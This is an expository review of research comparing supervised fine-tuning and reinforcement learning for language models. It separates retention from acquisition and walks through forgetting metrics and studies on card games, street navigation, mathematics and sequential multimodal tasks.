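# Retention and acquisition in comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the effect of starting from instruction-tuned models

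## Two questions that a comparison of fine-tuning methods can ask

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways to train a language model further after it has learned from a large body of general text. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In RL, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both, often one after the other, to turn a text predictor into an assistant or to improve it at a specific skill such as mathematics.

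Researchers have compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) many times since 2025, and RL has mostly done better. People often summarise the results by saying that RL generalises better and forgets less, which are two different findings. The first is about abilities that the model lacked before the training, and the second is about abilities it already had. An experiment designed to test one can provide almost no evidence about the other. Many of the experiments also start with a model that has already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so they partly measure whether that earlier training survives.

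### What comes before the comparison

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by running the model over a huge collection of text and adjusting the numbers to give more probability to the token that really came next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) as

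$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of parameters, $x$ is a text from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, and a base checkpoint is the copy saved after pretraining and before instruction tuning. A base model continues text, which is often a poor way to answer a question. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Lambert also shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base produced when it had to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly began with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling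 law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, also named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Instruction tuning produces most of that difference. It applies the pretraining loss to question-and-answer pairs in a fixed template, usually counting only the answer tokens. The resulting instruction-tuned checkpoint follows instructions, answers in a set format and refuses harmful requests. Released models with "Instruct" in their names have often had other kinds of training too. The Tülu 3 recipe, for example, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million pairs of better and worse answers, then a small RL run on about ten thousand prompts. A comparison of SFT with RL that starts from such a checkpoint is using a model that has already had both.

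The starting checkpoint is the model from which the compared runs begin, whatever kind of model that is, and researchers measure all change against it.

### The two objectives

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, one of the main studies of forgetting, set out both objectives side by side. In slightly simpler symbols than theirs, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to a particular prompt. For SFT the loss on that prompt is

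$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_y \pi^*(y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal source of answers that the model should imitate. Nobody has the whole of $\pi^*$. In practice there is a data set with an example answer or a few for each prompt, written by people or by a stronger model, and training raises the probability of those.

For RL the quantity to make large is

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0\big]$$

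The first term is the average reward $r$ over answers that the model itself generates. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term penalizes movement away from the starting checkpoint $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some RL runs remove the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

Most studies in this field use an RL algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. With right-or-wrong rewards, answers that are all wrong score the same, so GRPO gets no training signal from a task on which the starting checkpoint never succeeds.

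KL divergence, the penalty in the RL objective, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Suppose a starting model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained model from the starting one is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51. Because the order matters, KL is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one.

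Both objectives turn out to be KL divergences in disguise, with the terms in opposite orders. The SFT loss equals $\mathrm{KL}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$ plus a constant. The RL objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*]$ plus a constant, but here $\pi^*$ is a different target:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ there to make the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the starting checkpoint, multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and rescale. On paper, then, the perfect end point of RL with a KL penalty is a reweighting of answers that the starting checkpoint could already write, however rarely. This is one reason why people keep asking whether RL adds abilities or only brings them out.

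The order of the terms also determines which answers the average covers. RL averages over answers sampled from the current model during training, which are on-policy data. SFT averages over answers from another source, which are off-policy data. Lambert points out that "on-policy" is used loosely in work on human preferences, where it can also cover answers that an earlier checkpoint of the same model generated before training began. Under the strict definition, those answers are on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the model. Chen and colleagues later tested whether using these slightly outdated answers affects forgetting.

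### Retention and acquisition

Retention is how much of an ability the starting checkpoint had survives fine-tuning, and losing that ability is called forgetting. Acquisition is gaining an ability through fine-tuning that the starting checkpoint lacked, including ability on tasks outside the training data.

Chen and colleagues use two numbers that come close to this pair. Let $A_0(T)$ be the accuracy of the starting checkpoint on a task $T$, and $A_1(T)$ the accuracy of the fine-tuned model on the same task. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task:

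$$\text{gain} = A_1(T) - A_0(T)$$

The drop is the average fall in accuracy on $M$ other tasks $T_1,\dots,T_M$:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[A_0(T_j) - A_1(T_j)\big]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on arithmetic raises a model's arithmetic score from 40% to 70%, while its scores on three other tests go from 80% to 70%, from 60% to 60% and from 50% to 54%. The gain is 30 points. The average drop is $(10+0-4)/3$, or 2 points, which looks harmless even though the model lost ten points on the first test. The four-point rise on the third test may well be acquisition, but the formula counts it as a reduction in forgetting.

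Gain is a limited measure of acquisition because it covers only the task in the training data, and a model can improve on that task by learning the quirks of its examples. To find out whether an ability generalizes, researchers need an out-of-distribution test, whose tasks or rules differ from those in the training data.

Good retention does not imply acquisition. The learning rate sets how large a step the parameters take at each update. If it is zero, the fine-tuned model is identical to the starting checkpoint, so it forgets nothing and learns nothing, yet no model could beat it in a ranking by forgetting alone. Something close to this happens in practice. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained with RL, with its starting checkpoint on a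 dozen benchmarks. After correcting for guessing, they found that 1.3% of the questions had gone from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. The gains on the mathematics tests that the RL was meant to improve were negligible, and they conjecture that the model had hardly changed. Such excellent retention is not evidence in favor of RL.

Acquisition does not imply retention either, since a model can forget old tasks while learning a new one. The two measures can rank the methods in opposite orders. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on science questions. SFT adapted faster and forgot more, while RL kept more of the model's original circuits (the internal parts that work together on a given skill) and improved less on the task. The experiment covered only one model and one task, so the ranking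 may not hold for others.

Other neural networks face the same problems as language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a small neural network that had learned one set of addition facts abruptly lost them when it learned a second set. This effect became known as catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. Researchers came to see it as one side of a stability-plasticity trade-off, in which a network must take in new information without losing the old. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), which studied image classifiers that learn in stages, proposed separate metrics for forgetting and for intransigence, a model's inability to update its knowledge. The model with a learning rate of zero is completely intransigent. Avoiding intransigence is not enough for acquisition, however, because a model can learn every new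 task it is given and still carry nothing over to tasks it has never seen.

### Counting question by question

Even on a single test, comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning can miss most of what changed, because the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between questions gained and questions lost. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after fine-tuning and gets 60 right both times. It might have got 45 right both times, 15 right only before, 15 right only after, and 25 wrong both times. It would then have lost a quarter of the questions it could originally answer, with no change in accuracy. Given only the two scores, the number of questions lost could be anywhere from 0 to 40.

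Losing some correct answers while gaining others may not matter for some abilities, but Harmon and colleagues argue that it matters for knowledge, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore measure forgetting as the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and "backward transfer" as the share that went from wrong to right.

Most of their questions are multiple-choice, so some flips are luck. To correct for this they assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. If its accuracy is $\bar a$, lucky guesses then make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all questions. The number of flips to expect from chance, in either direction, is

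$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\mathrm{post}}\big)$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after training, and they subtract it from the raw count. If the 100 invented questions had four options each, lucky guesses would account for about 13 of the 60 right answers, the chance term would come to about 5 questions, and roughly 10 of the 15 losses would remain, with the same for the gains.

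That subtraction may well be too small. On the same assumptions, the model knows about 47 answers and guesses the other 53, getting 13 of them right by luck. If it guesses afresh on those 53 after training, three quarters of the 13 lucky answers become wrong, so 10 questions count as "lost" with no change in knowledge. Only 5 of the 15 losses would then be real. But a lightly fine-tuned model probably repeats many of its earlier guesses, which reduces the number of chance flips. INTELLECT-2's figures of 1.3% and 1.4% suggest that the noise left after the correction can be low, at least in a strong model that seldom has to guess.

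Near-cancellation also occurs in real models. The table compares Qwen2.5-14B's instruction-tuned checkpoint with its base checkpoint, using Harmon and colleagues' figures. These are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing.

| Group of tests | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal arts (history, law, philosophy and the like) | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Science and technology | 4.5 | 10.4 |
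| Mathematics | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Knowledge | 23.4 | 5.1 |
| Culture | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| All tests, including groups not shown | 8.0 | 8.9 |

In liberal arts, accuracy changes by only about a third of a point, although more than one question in ten has flipped. The bottom row is also almost unchanged, because it averages a large gain in mathematics with large losses in knowledge and culture. The culture result is weak evidence because it comes from only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

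These figures do not rank SFT against RL. For models trained on written-out reasoning, Harmon and colleagues pooled the two methods because forgetting and backward transfer looked similar under both. That similarity seems to conflict with the claim that RL causes less forgetting, but it is weak evidence either way because the pooled models also differ in their data, size and starting checkpoint.

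### Lost, gained, or only easier to see

A model can go from answering a question wrong to answering it right without having learned anything. Training may have made an existing ability show up in its answers, which is called elicitation. For example, the base Llama model above could already produce Bush's name but did not present it clearly as the answer.

The mathematics row shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Most of the questions in that group come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Harmon and colleagues gave the base checkpoints worked examples for this exam and had them answer without writing out any reasoning, while the instruction-tuned checkpoints reasoned step by step. Some of the 17.8% may therefore come from writing out the reasoning. Harmon and colleagues think the gains from instruction tuning probably reflect better elicitation.

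The same problem affects losses. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers inside program text, where the marking software could not find them. Others gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. The software marked these answers wrong, so questions the models had previously answered correctly were counted as forgotten, although the knowledge may have been intact. For the models with extra pretraining on code, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

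Researchers disagree about how much of fine-tuning is elicitation. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the later training. They left most of the pretraining as it was, so the model's underlying knowledge barely changed. But Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only for light fine-tuning, now that the leading developers put far more computing power into RL. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) treats whether SFT teaches new reasoning or mainly gets models to imitate the look of it as a central question, and reports several studies that lean towards imitation.

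### The criticism of the existing comparisons

The two questions are easy to confuse. Lambert's textbook first separates them, introducing retention as the "complementary question" to generalisation. A few pages later, after describing Chen and colleagues' work on forgetting, Lambert writes that the way RL moves probability around preserves prior knowledge and also enables better generalisation. Chen and colleagues designed their experiments to test the first of these claims.

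Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of SFT with RL "focus on *retention* (whether fine-tuning degrades existing abilities)" and neglect "the *acquisition* of new generalization". They add that these studies "often start from instruction-tuned models where confounds from alignment are hard to disentangle". Alignment here means the training that makes a model helpful and gets it to refuse harmful requests. They cite the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Song Lai and colleagues as examples, and use base checkpoints for their own main experiments.

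The complaint has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The part about retention criticises only people who cite studies of forgetting as evidence that RL generalises better. Such a study can be accurate and still not support that claim. The part about starting checkpoints is more serious because it casts doubt on the retention results themselves. If SFT mainly erodes a trained habit of refusing or of formatting answers, then the finding that "SFT forgets more" is largely about those habits.

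Chen and colleagues' study only partly fits the description. All four of its starting checkpoints are instruction-tuned, and Ren and colleagues object to this. But Chen and colleagues report both gain and drop for every run, so a method could not do well in their comparison just by leaving the model unchanged.

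## Card games and street navigation: the study behind "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on a card game and on a street-navigation task, then changed the rules or the pictures and tested it again. They wanted to know whether supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each teach something that carries over to new cases, which is a question about acquisition. Their results show that the tests also measured retention, and that some measured mostly retention.

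### The two tasks

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. For example, a hand of 5, 4, 10 and 7 can be solved with (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand contains at least one of them, so the model has to calculate with numbers that never came up in training. The prompt always includes the current rule.

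The navigation task, V-IRL, uses real streets. The model gets a list of directions such as "First, turn left to face east", along with what it can see and what it has done so far, and chooses whether to go forward, turn or stop. It trains on 1,000 routes in New York, where it has to name its turns by compass direction. In the test, it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" instead.

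Both tasks come in text and image versions. In the image versions, the model reads the cards from a picture or spots landmarks in street photographs. This allows a second kind of test, in which the rule stays the same but the images look different. For the card game, Chu and colleagues trained models on black suits and tested them on red ones. For navigation, they trained models in New York and tested them on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

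The model gets up to five tries per hand of cards and two per navigation step. After a wrong answer, a checking program adds its result to the prompt and the model answers again. A hand counts as solved if any try succeeds. For RL, the study uses PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the model's expected reward. In the card game, a correct formula earns 5 points and a wrong one loses between 1 and 3.

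### The starting checkpoint and the compute budget

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Chu and colleagues call it a base model in places, but the GitHub repository for *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (LeslieTrue, 2025) lists Llama-3.2-Vision-Instruct as the model for all the experiments. The starting checkpoint was therefore instruction-tuned, so Ren and colleagues' worry about such starting points applies here too.

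Chu and colleagues then gave the model a first round of SFT on the task so that it would follow the basic instructions. The SFT and RL runs they compare both start from the resulting checkpoint, which already has some skill at the task.

They gave both runs equal compute, which they estimated as

$$X_{\mathrm{SFT}} = 6N(D_{\mathrm{init}} + D_{\mathrm{SFT}}), \qquad X_{\mathrm{RL}} = 6N(D_{\mathrm{init}} + D_{\mathrm{RL}}) + 2N\lambda D_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

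where $N$ is the number of parameters, the $D$ terms count training tokens, and the last term is the cost of generating answers during RL. They put $\lambda$ at 6 for the card game and 5.1 for navigation. In the card game a token of RL therefore costs $18N$ and a token of SFT costs $6N$, so at equal compute the SFT run trains on three times as many tokens. Compute is a reasonable thing to hold equal. But SFT did worse on the changed tasks the longer it ran, so the choice of budget affects how bad it looks.

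### How much of the gap is loss

The gap between the two methods on a changed task has two parts:

$$A_{\mathrm{RL}} - A_{\mathrm{SFT}} = (A_{\mathrm{RL}} - A_0) + (A_0 - A_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

Here $A_0$ is the accuracy of the shared starting checkpoint. The first part is the accuracy RL added, and the second is the accuracy SFT lost. The table applies this split to Chu and colleagues' results, in per cent.

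| Change at test time | Start | After RL | After SFT | Share of the gap that is SFT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 | 70 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 | 65 |
| Turn commands, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 | 88 |
| Turn commands, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 | 78 |
| Card colour, images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 | 36 |
| New cities, images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 | 8 |

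The rows use different measures. The card figures are the share of hands solved, the turn-command figures are the share of individual steps that were correct, and the new-cities figures are the share of whole routes completed.

In all four tests with a changed rule, most of the gap between RL and SFT is ability that the starting checkpoint had and SFT removed. In text navigation, the most extreme case, the starting checkpoint got 80.8% of steps right with commands from outside the navigation training, but almost none right after more SFT. If the extra training had merely failed to generalise, accuracy would have stayed near 80.8%.

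The shares somewhat understate RL's effect where the starting score was high. In text navigation, RL added 11.0 of a possible 19.2 points, removing more than half of the errors. RL added only 3 to 3.5 points in the card game, which had far more room for improvement. That gain depended on how many tries the model had during RL. In a separate experiment on the text version, accuracy under the new card values rose by 0.48 points with one try per hand and by 5.99 with ten. RL may have partly taught the model how to use the checker's feedback.

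Lambert describes the navigation result as SFT destroying spatial reasoning that the model already had. This is a claim about retention, although it appears in a passage on generalisation, and it may be too strong. Chu and colleagues print one failure in full. The first instruction is to turn right to face northwest, and only the four relative turns are allowed as answers, but the trained model answers "northwest". The instruction contained both wordings, and the model chose the one that had been correct during training. Two wrong answers end the route, so a model with this habit can fail at the first turn every time, however much spatial reasoning it retains.

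### The same game, measured more often

If SFT is erasing something, accuracy under the new rule should fall as SFT goes on. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* by rerunning the card game with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B and testing many checkpoints. Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy with the new card values kept rising until about checkpoint 140, so SFT did teach it something that carried over to the new rule. After that, accuracy with the new values declined while accuracy with the old values kept improving.

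They also started RL from SFT checkpoints all along this curve. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy but rarely exceeded the early SFT peak. These results suggest that Chu and colleagues compared RL with an SFT run that had continued well past its peak accuracy.

The comparison with the peak gives SFT an advantage, because Jin and colleagues found the peak by looking at the out-of-distribution scores. A developer without those scores would not know when to stop, since training loss does not reveal the peak. The highest of many noisy measurements also tends to be slightly too high. Still, the same pattern appeared on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B, trained with SFT on written-out reasoning and then with RL on mathematics, averaged 55.3% on six tests outside mathematics at its SFT peak, 51.1% at the end of SFT and 54.6% after RL.

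### Where RL added ability

The new-cities test does not fit the retention reading. SFT lost one route out of 18, which is well within chance, while RL went from 3 completed routes to 14. The test is small, and the standard error on each score is about 10 percentage points, but a rise of 61 points is far too large to be noise. The previous best result on this benchmark was 44%, from a system that combined a separate vision model with one of OpenAI's closed models.

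Whole-route scoring makes the change look bigger, because a route succeeds only if every step is right. If routes had ten steps and errors were independent, the rise from 17% to 78% would mean that accuracy per step rose from about 84% to about 97.5%. That is still a large reduction in errors, in cities that were not in the training data.

RL also gained 17.6 points on the red-suit test, but this is weaker evidence about generalisation because SFT did poorly in the image version of the card game even on the trained task, and so had little to carry over to the red suits. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT settings, with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, and none got much beyond 30%. They suspect that SFT concentrated on the many tokens of the formula and neglected the few that name the cards.

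The reward in the RL runs also included a 1.5-point penalty for misreading the cards or failing to detect a landmark. Plain SFT has no equivalent that singles out the tokens describing them. Card recognition improved during RL and got worse during SFT. RL therefore seems to have added visual ability that transferred, though its reward directly targeted recognition. These tests can't show how much of that ability was new and how much was an existing skill that the reward brought out.

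### RL needs a checkpoint that sometimes succeeds

Chu and colleagues also tried RL on the text card game without the initial round of SFT, and no run improved. The model would start writing a Python program to search through the card combinations and reach its output limit before finishing. The checker found no usable answer, so there was nothing to reward. Chu and colleagues blame the poor instruction following of a base model, but the weights were instruction-tuned. General instruction tuning was evidently not enough for this format. DeepSeek's researchers had reported that RL could work without prior SFT, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model.

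Too much SFT before RL also caused problems. In the image version of navigation, a heavily over-trained SFT checkpoint got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new turn commands, and RL starting from it could not restore the lost accuracy. One likely reason is that RL still trained with the old commands, so it kept rewarding answers such as "northwest" in full.

Jin and colleagues' rerun of the card game puts rough limits on this. RL recovered lost accuracy only from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, which solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the trained rule. They argue that PPO needs both successes and failures to learn from. Too little SFT gives almost no successes, and too much gives almost no failures.

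The upper limit does not hold everywhere. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) continued SFT until the model had nearly memorised its training data, then ran RL from several checkpoints. Generalisation after RL improved sharply up to about 2,000 steps of SFT and then levelled off. The checkpoint at 4,000 steps, which had nearly memorised the data, did no worse. So memorising the SFT data does not in itself make a checkpoint a poor starting point for RL. The effect may depend on whether the memorised answers still earn full reward in the RL stage.

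### What one fixed prompt teaches

Chu and colleagues trained another model on examples that included failed tries and the checker's messages, to test whether their SFT data had been too narrow. They saw the same decline and concluded that SFT itself causes memorisation. But although the tries varied, the rule was the same in all of those examples. A king was always worth 10, so the model could ignore the sentence about card values without doing any worse in training.

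Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether that was the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the text card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training used the commands up, down, left and right, and the tests replaced them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. SFT failed as it had in the earlier study. Accuracy under new instructions rose briefly and then, in most cases, fell to near zero.

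They then measured skill at the task separately from following the prompt's instructions. A navigation answer counted as valid if it used the permitted commands, and a card answer if it was a legal formula that gave the face cards their stated values, whether or not the answer was correct. The share of valid answers started high and fell quickly during SFT. This is direct evidence of forgetting, since the models could follow the new instructions at the start and later did not.

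A second test used a "fake" environment, in which the prompt contained the new instructions but the scoring still followed the old ones. Llama scored 90% in fake Sokoban, compared with 92% in the ordinary game, and 68% in the fake card game, compared with 71%. It was ignoring the new instructions and still playing the old game. Qwen did the same in Sokoban, but in the fake card game it scored 1%, and it kept some ability to use new card values.

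As a remedy, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during training, using random words for the Sokoban commands and several values for the face cards. Separately, they tried examples that included written-out reasoning before the answer. These are Llama's success rates, in per cent, on selected tests.

| Training | Sokoban, trained commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Cards, trained values | Cards, face cards = 5 | Cards, face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
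|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 92 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91 | 91 | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 99 | 43 | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, both | 99 | 95 | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after brief SFT | 43 | 28 | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Training with varied instructions restored performance almost completely in Sokoban, with little or no loss on the trained task. It also restored performance in the card game when the face cards were worth 5. It hardly helped when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, the rule change that Chu and colleagues used. That test requires a model to read the rule and also calculate with unfamiliar numbers, and only written reasoning made a large difference. The fixed prompt therefore explains the collapse in instruction following well, but only part of the original card result.

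Another experiment supports the retention reading. Lin and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the model's parameters during ordinary SFT. The strongest penalty raised Llama's success in Sokoban with numbered commands from 0% to 62%, but lowered its score with the trained commands from 92% to 77%. Keeping the model near its starting checkpoint preserved an ability that the training data did not reinforce. In the card game, the same penalty mostly stopped the model from learning.

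The claim that SFT can match RL needs qualifying. The written reasoning used for SFT came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, with wrong answers filtered out, so the best SFT models were trained on the output of an RL model. Llama's RL run in Sokoban was also a weak baseline, at 43% on the trained task. Qwen's RL run reached 90% on that task and 69% with numbered commands, where SFT with varied instructions and reasoning reached 98%. Neither model earned enough reward when RL began from a cold start, so Lin and colleagues first gave both ten steps of SFT on the reasoning examples.

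### How many ways of solving a problem the data contain

The data explanation can also be tested by starting from base checkpoints, which have much less instruction-following to lose. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science questions and planning. They pointed out that RL with GRPO used eight answers to each problem, while SFT usually uses one, so they varied both the number of answers and the model that wrote them. The base checkpoint averaged 33.8% on the twelve benchmarks, and the RL model averaged 43.8%.

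| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model itself | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT matched RL when it was trained on enough answers from the right source. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, which Hou and colleagues describe as better generalisation. But that lead is about one standard error, and they trained each model only once, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were also nearly tied, at 42.6% for the best SFT mixture and 42.5% for RL.

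The full set had about 138,000 answers, of which nearly 99,000 were wrong. The wrong answers seem to have done no harm, perhaps because most of their steps were sound. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with correct answers, the average hardly changed. Repeating a smaller set of answers until it used the same compute as the full set gave worse results, so the number of different answers mattered more than the amount of training.

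These results are a poor argument for skipping RL, because the SFT that matched it used answers from the RL-trained model. Training on the same number of answers from the stronger outside model closed only about a third of the gap. The experiment does show that a model can learn this kind of generalisation by imitation if it has the right answers to imitate.

The gap also arose differently from the one in the card game. SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B left the average about a point above the base checkpoint, so almost all of RL's lead came from its own improvement and very little from SFT's losses. Part of that improvement is probably elicitation. Four of the twelve benchmarks account for nearly nine tenths of RL's total gain. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, RL raised the score from 9.2%, about what guessing would give, to 45.7%. The same SFT model scored 1.1%, far below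 guessing, which suggests that the marking software often could not find an answer to mark.

Hou and colleagues think that larger data sets help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They had another model, Qwen3-32B, label the methods in each answer, and it identified 138, from modular arithmetic to the pigeonhole principle. The answers generated during RL covered 137 of them. The SFT set from the RL-trained model covered 132 with eight answers per problem and 101 with one. To test whether the rarer methods matter, they trained a model on answers that used only the common ones. On MMLU-Pro, it then used rare methods in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for a model trained on the ordinary mixture. So the training data influence which methods a model uses later. Hou and colleagues don't report the two models' overall accuracy alongside these counts, so it is unclear how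 much the rare methods contribute to the average score.

They back this up with a theorem about a very small model. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each method, and each method has its own clue in the prompt. In the SFT data, method $k$ has share $p_k$, with one method common and the rest rare. The out-of-distribution test shows the clue for a single method, so only that method's answer is correct. After training, RL's error is of order $K^{-3}$ whichever methods the test uses. For SFT the result depends on the share:

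$$\begin{cases} \text{error} = O(K^{-3}) & \text{if } p_k \ge 1/\log K \\ \text{accuracy} \le 1/2 & \text{if } p_k \le 1/K \end{cases}$$

This happens because SFT strengthens the model's attention to a clue roughly in proportion to how often the matching answer appears in the data. The RL reward is the same for every correct answer, so RL strengthens attention to every clue equally.

The condition for SFT is hard to meet because the shares must add up to one. With 1,000 methods, at most six can have a share of $1/\log K$ or more. Taking more samples from the same source makes a rare method more likely to appear, but does not raise its expected share. The theorem is therefore more consistent with the finding that coverage matters than with the finding that SFT can catch up with RL across the board.

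The theorem's assumptions also favor RL. The model has one attention layer and takes one training step, and the link from each clue to its answer is fixed from the start. Training only has to direct attention to these links, which is elicitation. RL also uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, so it cannot miss a rare correct answer by chance. And since the theorem assumes $K$ is much larger than the number of questions, the untrained model already answers the training questions correctly almost every time. By contrast, Chu and colleagues' RL runs without prior SFT used a model that almost never produced an answer worth rewarding, and those runs failed.

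## Seven image-and-text tasks in sequence: forgetting in a multimodal model

Developers often want to teach a model several skills one after another, but each round of training can make the model worse at what it learned earlier. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text, on seven question-answering datasets in turn, without returning to earlier ones. This is one of the two studies that Ren and colleagues criticised for measuring retention starting from an instruction-tuned model. Its main result is about retention, but its scores also provide some evidence about learning, where SFT did at least as well as RL.

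### The forgetting measure

The datasets were, in order, ScienceQA (science questions with diagrams), TextVQA (reading text in photographs), VizWiz (questions that visually impaired people asked about photographs), GQA (objects and their positions), Geometry3K, PathVQA (pathology images) and Super-CLEVR (computer-generated scenes).

Let $P_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, with $T$ tasks in all. Lai and colleagues report the average final accuracy and a forgetting measure, FM, which compares each task's final accuracy with its best accuracy at any point since the model trained on it:

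$$\mathrm{AvgAcc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P_{T,i}, \qquad \mathrm{FM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(P_{T,i} - \max_{i\le k\le T} P_{k,i}\Big)$$

Under SFT, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence, so this task adds −19.1 points to the sum. Under GRPO it fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, which adds −2.6. The last task always adds zero, because no training follows it.

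The formula for FM does not include the starting checkpoint's score, so FM can miss the loss of an ability the model had before training. On Geometry3K, the model scored 37.7% before training and 20.2% at the end of SFT. When Lai and colleagues ran SFT on all seven datasets at once, the model scored only 18.1% on Geometry3K, so the loss probably happened during the geometry training itself. If so, FM includes almost none of it.

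### Final scores

| Task | Start | SFT, all at once | SFT in sequence | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 90.5 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| TextVQA | 62.8 | 69.9 | 55.8 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| VizWiz | 45.5 | 64.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 48.9 | 51.6 |
| GQA | 47.2 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 62.4 |
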